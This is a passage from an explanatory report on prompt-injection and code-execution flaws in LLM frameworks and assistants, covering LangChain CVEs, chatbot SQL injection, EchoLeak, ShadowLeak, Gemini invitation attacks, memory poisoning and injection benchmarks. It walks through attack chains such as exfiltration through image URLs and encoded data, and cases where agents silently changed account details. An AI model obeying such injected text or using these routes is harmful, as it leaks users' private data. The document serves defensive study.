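### Python written by the model

Language models in early 2023 were unreliable at arithmetic, so LangChain offered LLMMathChain, which had the model turn a question into Python code and then ran the code. In versions up to 0.0.131, injected text could get the model to write an arbitrary program, which the chain passed to `exec`, the Python function that runs any code it receives. MITRE (2023) published this vulnerability on 5 April 2023 under the public identifier CVE-2023-29374. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10, since an attacker needed no account and no action by a victim. LangChain later replaced Python in this chain with numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, which greatly limits what injected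 text can do.

PALChain applied the same idea to word problems, with the model writing a program whose output was the answer. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces the flaw to the same `exec` function and also scores it 9.8. Version 0.0.236 fixed the flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023).

The chain still had its interpreter, and by September 2023 it relied on checks of the generated code. It could reject import statements, which load additional modules, and calls to any of four functions on a blocklist. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the checks missed another way to load a module in Python, and reported the problem, now CVE-2023-44467, on 1 September. The next day, LangChain put a warning on the download page of its experimental package. It also extended the blocklist, and versions from 0.0.306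 on are not affected.

Switching LLMMathChain to numexpr was a better repair than using a blocklist. The model can still write a malicious program, but the chain no longer has a general interpreter to run it. A blocklist has to anticipate every way of doing harm in Python, which Palo Alto Networks describes as highly dynamic, and the first list had already failed.

### How common code execution was

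Liu and colleagues looked for such flaws systematically. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that execute code and works backwards through a framework's source to the functions that application developers call. It found 51 such paths across 11 frameworks, and 44 of the paths could lead to arbitrary code execution. The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Five were in LangChain, including in three agents that answered questions about data tables by running model-written Python without checking it (CVE-2023-39659).

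The researchers then tested 51 real applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They successfully attacked 17, running code on the server in 16 cases and injecting SQL in one. In 14 cases, an attacker could have taken full control of the server.

The success rate of one in three is hard to interpret because the sample was not random. The researchers picked applications that used a vulnerable function or whose descriptions resembled those of such applications. However, many of the 34 failures had nothing to do with security. About 38% of the failed applications did not work properly, and another 29% could not execute code. Excluding these 23 applications, the attacks succeeded against 17 out of 28.

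A few applications ran the generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server, so an attacker typing into the chat could reach only their own machine. Liu and colleagues found this setup rare, since it loads slowly and supports fewer Python libraries. In other frameworks, long prompt templates made attacks less reliable by surrounding the attacker's short request with detailed instructions about the task. This protection was unintended, and the researchers could get around it.

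These measurements are out of date, because the applications mostly used models of the GPT-3.5 generation and LangChain has changed many times since. The study still shows how little separated chat input from code execution on a server in 2023. The average path from a developer's function call to the code that executed the model's output was only two to six steps long.

### Queries written by the model

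Databases are harder to secure because a chatbot that answers questions about a database has to run queries. Pedro and colleagues gave their mock job board a connection that allowed every kind of SQL statement, which left the model as the only safeguard. With LangChain's standard template, a visitor could delete a table, change another user's phone number or list everyone's contact details just by asking the chatbot.

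The researchers then added restrictions to the template, telling the model never to modify data or show one user another user's records. These stopped the crudest attempts, but not more carefully worded ones. Two further attacks were indirect, with the injected text placed in a job advertisement. The first made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no jobs. The second made an agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the password and take over the account. The agent then answered the visitor's original question without mentioning the change. A chain could not carry out the second attack because it runs only one query per question.

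Across 30 runs with GPT-3.5, every attack worked every time except the false report that there were no jobs, which succeeded in 60% of runs against the agent. The researchers also tested six other models from 2023. GPT-4 resisted best, but more elaborate prompts still worked against it. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email address changed, but the agent either revealed the attack in its answer or got stuck repeating the change.

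The earlier tests used a purpose-built site. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the later conference version of the study by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, also tested five real open-source applications. Two hired security analysts spent at most three hours attacking each one and found at least one working attack on all five. A model the researchers trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11 of 23 scenarios, mostly against GPT-3.5.

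One of the five, dataherald, refused in its own code to run any query that modified data. The analysts could make it give a false answer but could not alter the database. The defences that the researchers tried on a mock bookshop showed a similar pattern:

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | All four that changed data | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the user's own records | Both that read other people's data | About 2 milliseconds |
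| Loading the user's data into the prompt beforehand | Both that read other people's data | Under 1 millisecond, but longer prompts |
| A second model that inspects the query results | Both indirect attacks | About 0.4 seconds |

Only the second model stopped the false report about jobs, because the query in that attack was legitimate and the damage came when the first model read the result. But the second model also reads untrusted content and is open to injection itself, so Pedro and colleagues consider it a partial defence.

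The success rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which developers have trained much harder to resist injection. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' own update, already treats GPT-4's greater resistance as incidental and no substitute for a control outside the model. It lists CVE-2024-8309 and CVE-2025-67509 among the published flaws in which frameworks ran model-written queries with too little filtering. The first is in a LangChain component that queries graph databases. Public reports of anyone destroying a customer database this way remain rare, which the researchers attribute partly to limited disclosure.

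### Web requests, files and saved conversations

Several LangChain flaws did not depend on the model. One was in LangChain's sitemap loader. A sitemap is a file in which a website lists its pages, and the loader fetched every address in the file so that the model could read the pages. Until version 0.0.317, it did not check where those addresses led. An attacker could supply a sitemap that listed addresses on a company's internal network, and the company's server, which had access to that network, would fetch them. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. Palo Alto Networks, which found the flaw in October 2023 (CVE-2023-46229), warned that it could expose internal data and, where an internal service was badly designed, let an attacker run commands. The fix lets developers restrict the loader to a list of permitted domains.

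*LangDrained*, a March 2026 report from the security company Cyera (Tokarev, 2026), described three more routes to private data. Only one of the flaws was new to the public by then, and it was in how LangChain loads prompt templates from files (CVE-2026-34070). A template's configuration can specify a separate file of examples, and LangChain opened whatever file the configuration specified. Someone who shared a template on a company's AI platform could have pointed it at a file of passwords on the server. LangChain fixed this in version 1.2.22 of its core package. The loading function had an earlier flaw in 2023, when it used `eval`, another Python function that executes text, on the contents of a prompt file (CVE-2023-34541).

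Another of the three was a conventional SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644). LangGraph can save an agent's conversations in SQLite, a small database, and search them by labels such as the user's name. Its developers protected the label values with parameterised queries, the kind of fix Willison had hoped for in language models, but pasted the label names straight into the SQL. In Tokarev's example, a company lets employees search their own conversations with an HR assistant, and one employee uses a manipulated label name to read everybody's. Version 3.0.1 of the SQLite package checks the names.

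Tokarev's claim that the three routes threaten "any enterprise LangChain deployment" is too broad. The file flaw matters only if an application accepts template configurations from outsiders, and the SQL flaw only if it uses the SQLite package and lets users choose the label names. Tokarev himself describes SQLite as a popular choice for local use and development.

### The serialization flaw

The third of Tokarev's routes, CVE-2025-68664, combined injected text with an ordinary programming error. Programs often serialize the objects in their memory, converting them into a form that can be stored or transmitted, and later rebuild the objects from it. LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key, `lc`. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), LangChain's serialization functions did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key. When LangChain later loaded that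 data, it treated the data as one of its own objects and built the object.

Outsiders usually cannot pass data directly to these functions, but a model's output can reach them. According to Cyata, the security company that reported the flaw in December 2025, a model's response includes fields of additional information, and injected text can influence their contents. LangChain serialized and rebuilt these fields during routine work such as streaming events, logging and saving message history. The maintainers' advisory lists 12 such routes. Once the injected text had reached the model, the attack therefore required no unusual step by the developer or the user.

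The main consequence was theft of secrets. Applications commonly keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program, and LangChain by default let a rebuilt object read them. Cyata also found a permitted type of object that made a web request as soon as LangChain created it. An attacker could have used it to send a secret to an address of their choice without seeing the model's replies. Cyata did not find a way to run arbitrary code through the rebuilding step alone, though an attacker could do so if the application later used the object to fill in a certain kind of template.

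LangChain released fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package. They escape the reserved key, restrict which objects the framework rebuilds, stop it from reading environment variables by default and block the dangerous templates. The faulty code had been public for two and a half years. Cyata's researcher thinks it went unnoticed because a missing line is harder to spot than a wrong one. Tokarev's team reported the same flaw at almost the same time.

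### What a patch can and cannot fix

After the update, a model that follows injected text can still write the reserved key into its response, but LangChain now restores it as plain data, so the key has no effect. The patch fixed the bug completely without making the model any less vulnerable to injection. This was possible because LangChain, unlike the model, has a real boundary between its own objects and other people's data, which the old code failed to enforce in this case.

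Most published flaws in this kind of software seem to be ordinary software weaknesses. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for packages related to language models and sorted them by the standard categories of software weakness. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The study found no programming weakness specific to language models. The models still add new risk that the advisories don't capture, because advisories describe defects in a package's code, and a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is not a defect in LangChain's code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities and separates those with the model in the loop from those in the surrounding ecosystem.

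The division is less clear for the chatbots that write SQL. A patch can block deletions, but the chatbot must still run queries to do its job, and some harmful queries look exactly like useful ones. The mail assistant has the same problem. Even a fully updated copy of LangChain would forward the tax documents unless the developer had added their own restriction.

LangChain's security policy makes developers responsible for that restriction and for the security of the tools they connect. It tells them to grant only the permissions an application needs and to assume that a model may use any credentials in any way those credentials allow. If a database password permits deletion, for example, the developer should expect the model to delete something. The table-reading agents that Liu and colleagues attacked are still in the experimental package, but they no longer start unless the developer sets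 an option called `allow_dangerous_code`. This makes accidental use less likely but doesn't make the code safer once the option is on.

LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, includes a component that lets developers list the tools that need a person's approval. When the model calls one of these tools, the framework saves its state and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject the call. Calls to other tools run immediately, so if a developer lists the tool for sending mail but forgets the one for deleting events, the model can delete calendar events without approval.

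Version 1 can also run an agent's shell commands inside a container, a closed-off environment on the server, though by default it runs them directly on the host machine. A container limits the damage from model-written code as long as the code can't escape. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran its Python code in a container, but researchers found a way to escape it (CVE-2023-37273). The mail assistant would gain little from a container, because its mail tool needs outside access to work.

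## How a malicious email or invitation takes over an assistant and leaks data

In 2025 and early 2026, security researchers published attacks on assistants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that needed only emails or calendar invitations. The assistants were finished products with real users, and the attacks required no stolen password or outdated library. The attacks followed roughly the same stages, as does the example of the mail assistant and the stranger who wants the tax documents.

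| Stage | What the attacker needs | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The victim's address, and a mailbox or calendar open to strangers | A spam filter, or a calendar that ignores unknown senders |
| Retrieval | A question from the user that brings the text into the context | The application leaves outside mail out of the context |
| Redirection | A model that follows the text | A filter removes the text, or the model ignores it |
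| Tool use | A tool that can read private data or change something | The tool is missing, or the user has to confirm the call |
| Exfiltration | A route to a place the attacker can read | The application blocks or checks the route |
| Persistence | Permission to write to memory, and a later session that loads the entry | The assistant saves nothing after reading outside content |

Not every attack uses all six stages. An attacker who only wants to delete a meeting can stop after tool use, and one who gets the tax documents on the first attempt doesn't need persistence.

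For a theft, the chances at each stage multiply. Let $D$ stand for delivery, $R$ for retrieval, $M$ for the model following the text and making the tool calls, and $E$ for the data arriving where the attacker can read it. Then

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(D)\; P(R \mid D)\; P(M \mid D, R)\; P(E \mid D, R, M).$$

Published success rates usually cover only the last two factors, because the researchers put the email in the mailbox and type the user's question themselves. So a 50% rate in such a test doesn't mean that half of all malicious emails succeed. The rate is still a concern, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no extra cost.

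### Getting the text into the context

An attacker can easily deliver a malicious message because mailboxes accept messages from strangers. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of Google's Gemini assistants, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address and has no special expertise in attacking AI. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of an attack on Microsoft's assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) also assume that the email gets past the organisation's spam filter. The email contains only text, so a filter that looks for malicious attachments would not detect it.

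Users can make malicious invitations harder to deliver by changing a setting in Google Calendar. The calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default and don't know that the setting matters for security. Google warns that the known-senders option may reveal to other people that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage some users from choosing it. The option also doesn't protect against an attacker the victim knows. The researchers' examples include a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the victim is.

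The malicious text has no effect until it enters the assistant's context, and how easily that happens depends on the product. If a user asks an assistant for today's mail, it will read all of it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, instead searches the user's mail, files and chats for passages relevant to the question and adds those to the context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Such systems often represent each passage as a vector and pick the ones closest to the question, so a short email on a single topic would rarely be retrieved. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an email that Ravia's team designed so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions about many different workplace topics. It worked in the team's demonstration, but Ravia gives no success rate.

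These attacks require the victim to ask the assistant a question that leads it to read the malicious email, but the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. The people who discover such attacks often call them "zero-click", but Nassi and colleagues classify their own as "1/2-click" because the victim has to ask that question. They point out that people check their mail and meetings several times a day, so the attacker rarely has to wait long.

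The user may never see the malicious text. An email can contain words in tiny or white letters, which a person overlooks but the model reads like any others. The text doesn't have to be hidden, though. In the Gemini study, it was in the titles of invitations and the subject lines of emails, where anyone could see it. But a user who asks an assistant to read the calendar aloud presumably isn't looking at it.

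### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and homes. In these products, an orchestrator, the model that interacts with the user, plans the task and passes parts of it to specialised agents for mail, the calendar, home appliances or the phone's apps. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start another agent and kept each agent's context private.

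The weak point was the agents' output, which the orchestrator has to read to answer the user. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned their titles, including the one with the injected text. This put the text in the context of the orchestrator, which could start any other agent. In several demonstrations, the harmful action came one turn later. For example, Gemini opened the apartment's windows after the user thanked it for reading out the calendar.

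The study sorts its 14 scenarios into five classes and rates the risk of each scenario:

| Threat class | Scenarios, with the study's risk rating |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning, which affects one conversation | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning, which affects later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse, where the agent that read the text also does the damage | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
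| Automatic agent invocation, where a different agent does the damage | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation, where Gemini opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking email (critical), a worm (critical) |

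The last class worked only on Android, where Gemini had permission to open other apps. In the meeting demonstration, injected text got Gemini to build a web address containing the titles of six meetings and open it in the phone's browser. Opening the address sent the titles to a server that logged the request. The email demonstration leaked the subject line of one message the same way. In the video-streaming demonstration, Gemini opened the Zoom app and joined the attacker's meeting.

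Some of the 14 are better supported than others. Nassi and colleagues took the disinformation case from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They present phishing and the worm mainly as extensions of attacks they had already shown, reasoning that an assistant that displays an attacker's link to a fundraising page could just as easily display one to a fake login page.

The ratings come from a method that the researchers adapted from a car-industry security standard. A scenario's impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Deleting a meeting counts as minor because the user can easily reschedule it. Opening a window counts as critical, because someone could photograph the user at home. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. By the researchers' description, a typical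 attack scores

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

for equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction, in that order. "Very likely" starts at 2.4. A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they examined pose a high to critical risk, but ten of the 14 threats on their list do, which is 71%. They may have counted the video stream twice, since they demonstrated it with both an invitation and an email. The percentage describes only the scenarios they chose to examine. It is not the chance that an attack on Gemini succeeds, and the study gives no success rates.

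The researchers then rated the threats again on the assumption that suitable defences were in place. Six came out as medium, four as low and four as very low. This result is easy to misread as a test of Google's fixes. The defences they scored were the ones they proposed themselves, such as stricter isolation between agents, a confirmation before an action that follows from outside data, and a comparison of what the assistant does with and without that data. They estimated that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, expert knowledge of AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood to

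$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} \approx 1.17,$$

just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". The window of opportunity already has the maximum score, but one more point on any of the other five would make the attacks "moderately likely", and the six medium risks would be high again. An attacker who needed weeks instead of months would be enough.

Google describes its changes in its full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair publish on the study's website. Gemini now asks for confirmation before potentially risky operations that involve the user's Workspace data, several applications or a device. Google also improved the detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations internally and found its defences robust against them. Google calls the scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, although the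 researchers had filmed the attacks on production software.

### EchoLeak and the image that loads itself

In January 2025, Ravia's team at Aim Labs found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs was part of the security company Aim Security and now belongs to Cato, another security company. Ravia's account ends by recommending the team's own product against such attacks. Reddy and Gujral, at George Washington University, also describe the case, but they rely on Aim's account for the facts.

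Copilot could read the user's mail, files and chat history, but according to Reddy and Gujral it could not send email on its own. The only thing it could reliably produce was an answer on the user's screen, so the researchers used the answer to leak data. The browser automatically loads any image in an answer, and the image's address can carry data. When the user asked an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the malicious email and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the most sensitive information in the context. The browser requested the image, and the attacker's server recorded the address.

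The attack had to get past four of Microsoft's safeguards. The first, a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming content, missed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect and adds that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce. The second safeguard removed external links and images from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every notation for them.

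The third safeguard was the browser's content security policy, a list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The list excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The browser contacted this service, which then contacted the attacker's server. Finally, the attack got Copilot to omit the malicious email from the documents it normally names as sources for an answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

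With only the first two safeguards defeated, the attack still needed the user to click a link. Ravia's team first got around the browser policy through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Using the Teams service instead removed that requirement and made the leak automatic. A stricter policy on what the Teams service would fetch could have prevented this, even if the model followed every instruction in the email.

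Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before publication, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips those links and images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside mail out of some of Copilot's answers. Excluding outside mail stops the attack at retrieval, but Copilot then can't use that mail even when it might be relevant.

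Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak has no known victims either, so by that standard it is also theoretical. Willison (2025), in a post on Ravia's findings, called it an extended variant of a link-based data theft that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim. He argues that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or let the attacker steal only very limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

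### ShadowLeak and the request from OpenAI's servers

In ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, an agent reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web, a combination that meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email got this agent to search the inbox for an employee's name and address and send them to an outside server. Radware sells security products and promotes one for AI agents in the post.

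The email was disguised as a message about a company restructuring, and its formatted text contained instructions for the agent. The victim asked the agent for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read both the malicious email and a genuine one from the personnel department. It then used its browsing tool to open a web address that contained the employee's details.

This was harder than in Copilot. Radware's first attempts asked for the data openly, and the agent refused. It also refused when the researchers presented the request as the user's own. Later emails persuaded the model, but it often would not open the suspicious address, or opened it without including the personal data. The agent displayed part of its reasoning, which the researchers used to see which step had failed and adjust the next email. In the version that worked reliably, the model encoded the data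 first, so the layer that carried out the web request received only a meaningless string.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. In its shorter summary, *ShadowLeak* (2025), it reports a rate of roughly half for a simple instruction and a plain address. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI quotes part of what appears to be the same email that Radware published and reports a 50% success rate in testing. In both companies' tests, the user's question suited the attacker because it asked the agent to check every source that might have information about the new employee process. A user who asked only for a list of unanswered emails might have been at less risk, but neither company reports such a test.

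OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, before Radware published it. ShadowLeak differed from EchoLeak mainly in where the data leaked from. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer made the victim's browser send the request, so a company that monitored its network had a chance of noticing. In ShadowLeak, the agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so the data never passed through the user's computer or the company's network on its way out. The screen showed nothing unusual. Radware concludes that the victim's organisation would have no traces to examine afterwards.

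*Silent Egress* (2026), a laboratory study, found that an agent's visible answer was a poor guide to whether it had leaked data. The agent automatically previewed web addresses, and injected text made it send an unintended request with a probability of about 0.89, while the user received a harmless-looking reply. Safety checks that examined only the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Network traffic was far more informative, and the control runs produced no false alarms. Spreading the data over several requests could evade a check that looked at each request separately, but it also made the theft less reliable and reduced the study's main measure of leakage by 73%. For a hosted agent such as Deep Research, however, the useful traffic log belongs to the provider, not to the organisation whose mail is leaking.

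### A calendar event as the way out

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a Gemini flaw that let an attacker steal calendar data without using a web address. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that the attacker sent an invitation with injected text in its description. The text did nothing until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, and put the summary in the description of a new calendar event. The attacker could read the event, while the user received a harmless answer to their question.

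This method of leaking data works only if the attacker can see the event, which depends on who is invited or how the user shares the calendar. But it has a great advantage for the attacker, because every step is something a calendar assistant is supposed to do. A user could reasonably ask Gemini to summarise the week's meetings and put the summary in a new event. For this reason, Miggo describes the injected text as "syntactically innocuous" and argues that defences that look for suspicious patterns are inadequate. A link filter would not have stopped the attack either, because it used no links.

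Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, but SecurityWeek doesn't explain how. SiliconANGLE's 19 January report, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), also describes the flaw as already mitigated. If the confirmations that Google introduced after the earlier invitation study were already in place when Miggo ran its test, they did not cover the creation of this event. That would be understandable, since adding an event looks low-risk, and whether it leaks data depends on what the event contains and who can read it.

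### Comparing the exits and their fixes

Outgoing mail is the most obvious way to steal the tax documents, yet it was not the exit in any of the product attacks above. The researchers used whatever else the assistant could do:

| Exit | Where it worked | What let the data through | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image that the browser loads | EchoLeak | A trusted Microsoft service passed the request on | Microsoft changed Copilot on its servers |
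| A link that the user clicks | A first version of EchoLeak | The link filter missed some notations | The same |
| An address that the phone's browser opens | The Gemini invitation study | Gemini could open other apps | Google added confirmations and stronger link checks |
| A request from the provider's servers | ShadowLeak | The agent could open addresses of the attacker's choice | OpenAI fixed the flaw and has since described a check on each address |
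| An email | The mock assistant built by Greshake and colleagues | The assistant could write to anyone | Limits on recipients, or a person's approval |
| A new calendar event | The January 2026 Gemini flaw | The attacker could read the event | Google fixed it without details in the published accounts |

One defence is to check the content of outgoing requests for secrets, but the check has to recognise a secret to block it. *The Framing Gap* (2026) argues that an attacker can defeat such a check by getting the model to encode the data first. ShadowLeak did this successfully against a real product. *The Framing Gap* finds two alternatives more robust because neither has to recognise the secret. The application can restrict where data may go, or keep the secret away from the part of the system that the injected text controls.

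EchoLeak shows that data can leak even when an assistant's page may contact only permitted domains. Copilot's page had this restriction, but one permitted service forwarded requests to other servers. A single service that does this can defeat the whole list. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) raises the same problem, since many legitimate websites redirect visitors elsewhere. It adds that a short list blocks too much of the web, and that frequent warnings train people to click through them.

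OpenAI therefore checks the complete address instead of the domain. A separate crawler, which has no access to conversations or accounts, records addresses that it finds on public pages. An agent may automatically open any address the crawler has already recorded. For other addresses, the software either directs the agent to a different site or shows the user the address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI reasons that an address that was public before the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's private data.

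The URL in ShadowLeak ended in an encoded version of one employee's name and home address. No crawler would have found that URL on a public page, so with this check the agent could not have opened it silently. Encoding the data doesn't help the attacker get past the check, which does not interpret the string. But if the user sees a warning, the protection depends on the user's decision, and the encoding makes it hard for them to see that the URL contains personal data.

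By March 2026 OpenAI was calling this mechanism Safe Url and applying it to searches and page visits in Deep Research and to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its browser. OpenAI says the check is meant to stop data from leaking unnoticed through the web address itself, and does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. It also can't stop an assistant from writing private data into a shared calendar event or an email to the attacker, because no web address is involved. Those tools need separate checks.

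### Planting an instruction in memory

Gemini's memory feature, Saved Info, stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations. In the attack that Nassi and colleagues describe, an injection takes over one conversation and then gets Gemini to save an entry in Saved Info. The entry could be an instruction to recommend a particular investment whenever the subject comes up.

This works only if the assistant can write to memory on its own. Getting the model to act on the entry later is probably easier than the original injection. Users put their own preferences in Saved Info, so it is reasonable for the model to treat an entry there as the user's wish, and nothing in the text shows that it came from a stranger's invitation.

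The study's low rating for this class deserves some scepticism. Nassi and colleagues rated only one scenario, disinformation, which they thought would do little harm, so the rating reflects that example more than the technique. A saved instruction that leaked the user's mail each week would presumably be at least as serious as the one-off leak, which they rated critical.

The researchers propose that the assistant not update Saved Info once it has used a tool that brings in outside data. This would stop the stranger's email from adding an entry directly, but it would also stop the assistant from saving a new flight time from an airline's email when the user wants it to. Asking the user to confirm the exact text of the entry would be less restrictive.

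Deleting the conversation does not remove the memory entry, or the email or invitation that caused it. If the user deletes only the entry, the same invitation could cause the assistant to save it again the next time the user asks about their calendar.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all these product attacks, but evidence that criminals are trying the same thing became more concrete in 2026. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such text proves that somebody made an attempt, but it would take separate evidence to show that an agent paid. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking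 agents this way.

The most relevant case for a mail assistant came from Barracuda, another security company, in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign whose emails targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. The emails carried a password-protected attachment, which ordinary mail scanners have trouble inspecting, and included the password in the message. They also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, in case the recipient had overlooked it.

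The email Barracuda examined looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score. This one email gives some support to Reddy and Gujral's assumption about delivery.

The campaign also differs from the research cases in that the assistant only has to produce a misleading summary, and a person then completes the attack by opening the attachment. Barracuda describes a similar attack in which an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a fake priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. Microsoft's and OpenAI's fixes for outgoing addresses would not affect such attacks.

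Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report mentions no confirmed victim. Zscaler and Barracuda, which reported the hidden text on websites and in emails, are security vendors, as are Aim and Radware, which found the flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT. This is a reason for caution about claims of how urgent or common the threat is. Their technical findings can still be sound, and Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed and fixed the two flaws.

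OpenAI, which has a different interest and a better view of its own product, writes that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT mostly try to send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. But a company is more likely to know about an attack that the model refused than about one that succeeded.

For the same reason, the lack of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary malware. A company that lost data through ShadowLeak would have found no infected computer and no suspicious traffic on its own network. Only the provider could have checked. For EchoLeak, the provider was Microsoft, which said that nobody had exploited the flaw.

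## How resistance to prompt injection is measured

Companies know little about real attacks, so most evidence on how well assistants resist prompt injection comes from staged ones. A tester plants a malicious message in a mock mailbox, lets the assistant work, and checks what it did. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal.

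### What a test contains

A test of the mail assistant would need a user task, such as summarising today's mail, and planted content, here the stranger's email. It would also need an attacker goal, here getting the tax documents to an outside address, and a way to check whether the attack succeeded, such as searching the mock mailbox for a message to that address. The tester also has to measure how often the user gets a correct summary, with and without the planted email, because otherwise an assistant that refused to open any mail would get a perfect score.

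Counting attempts can give a very different result from counting scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests the company ran on the model, includes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third.

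AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) turned these parts into a reusable test with 97 user tasks, covering a simulated office workspace, Slack chat, travel agency and bank. The workspace has mail, calendar and file tools, 40 user tasks and six attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 240 attacked cases for the workspace and 629 in total. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts instead of a second model, which an injection might also mislead.

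The models of 2024 completed less than 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks even with no attack present, and the attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. Some of that apparent resistance may have been due to limited capability, since an agent that fails a third of its user's tasks will presumably also fail some of the attacker's.

LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft and academic partners opened in December 2024, more closely resembled an attack emailed by a stranger. Contestants wrote messages to a mock mail assistant and tried to make it send an email that its user had not requested. The organisers varied the model, the defences and the way the assistant retrieved mail. They collected 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants and recorded how far each one got, including whether the assistant retrieved it and whether a detector caught it. Contestants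 could see these results and revise their next message, so the contest tested defences against attacks that adapt, which a test with a fixed list of attacks does not. Some contestants got past the defences. The contest used models that are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence of how the assistants of late 2026 would perform.

Several later tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models saturate them, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate one model from another. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for the same reason. A saturated test shows that models have learned to resist the attacks it includes, but not whether they can resist others.

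### The Gray Swan benchmark

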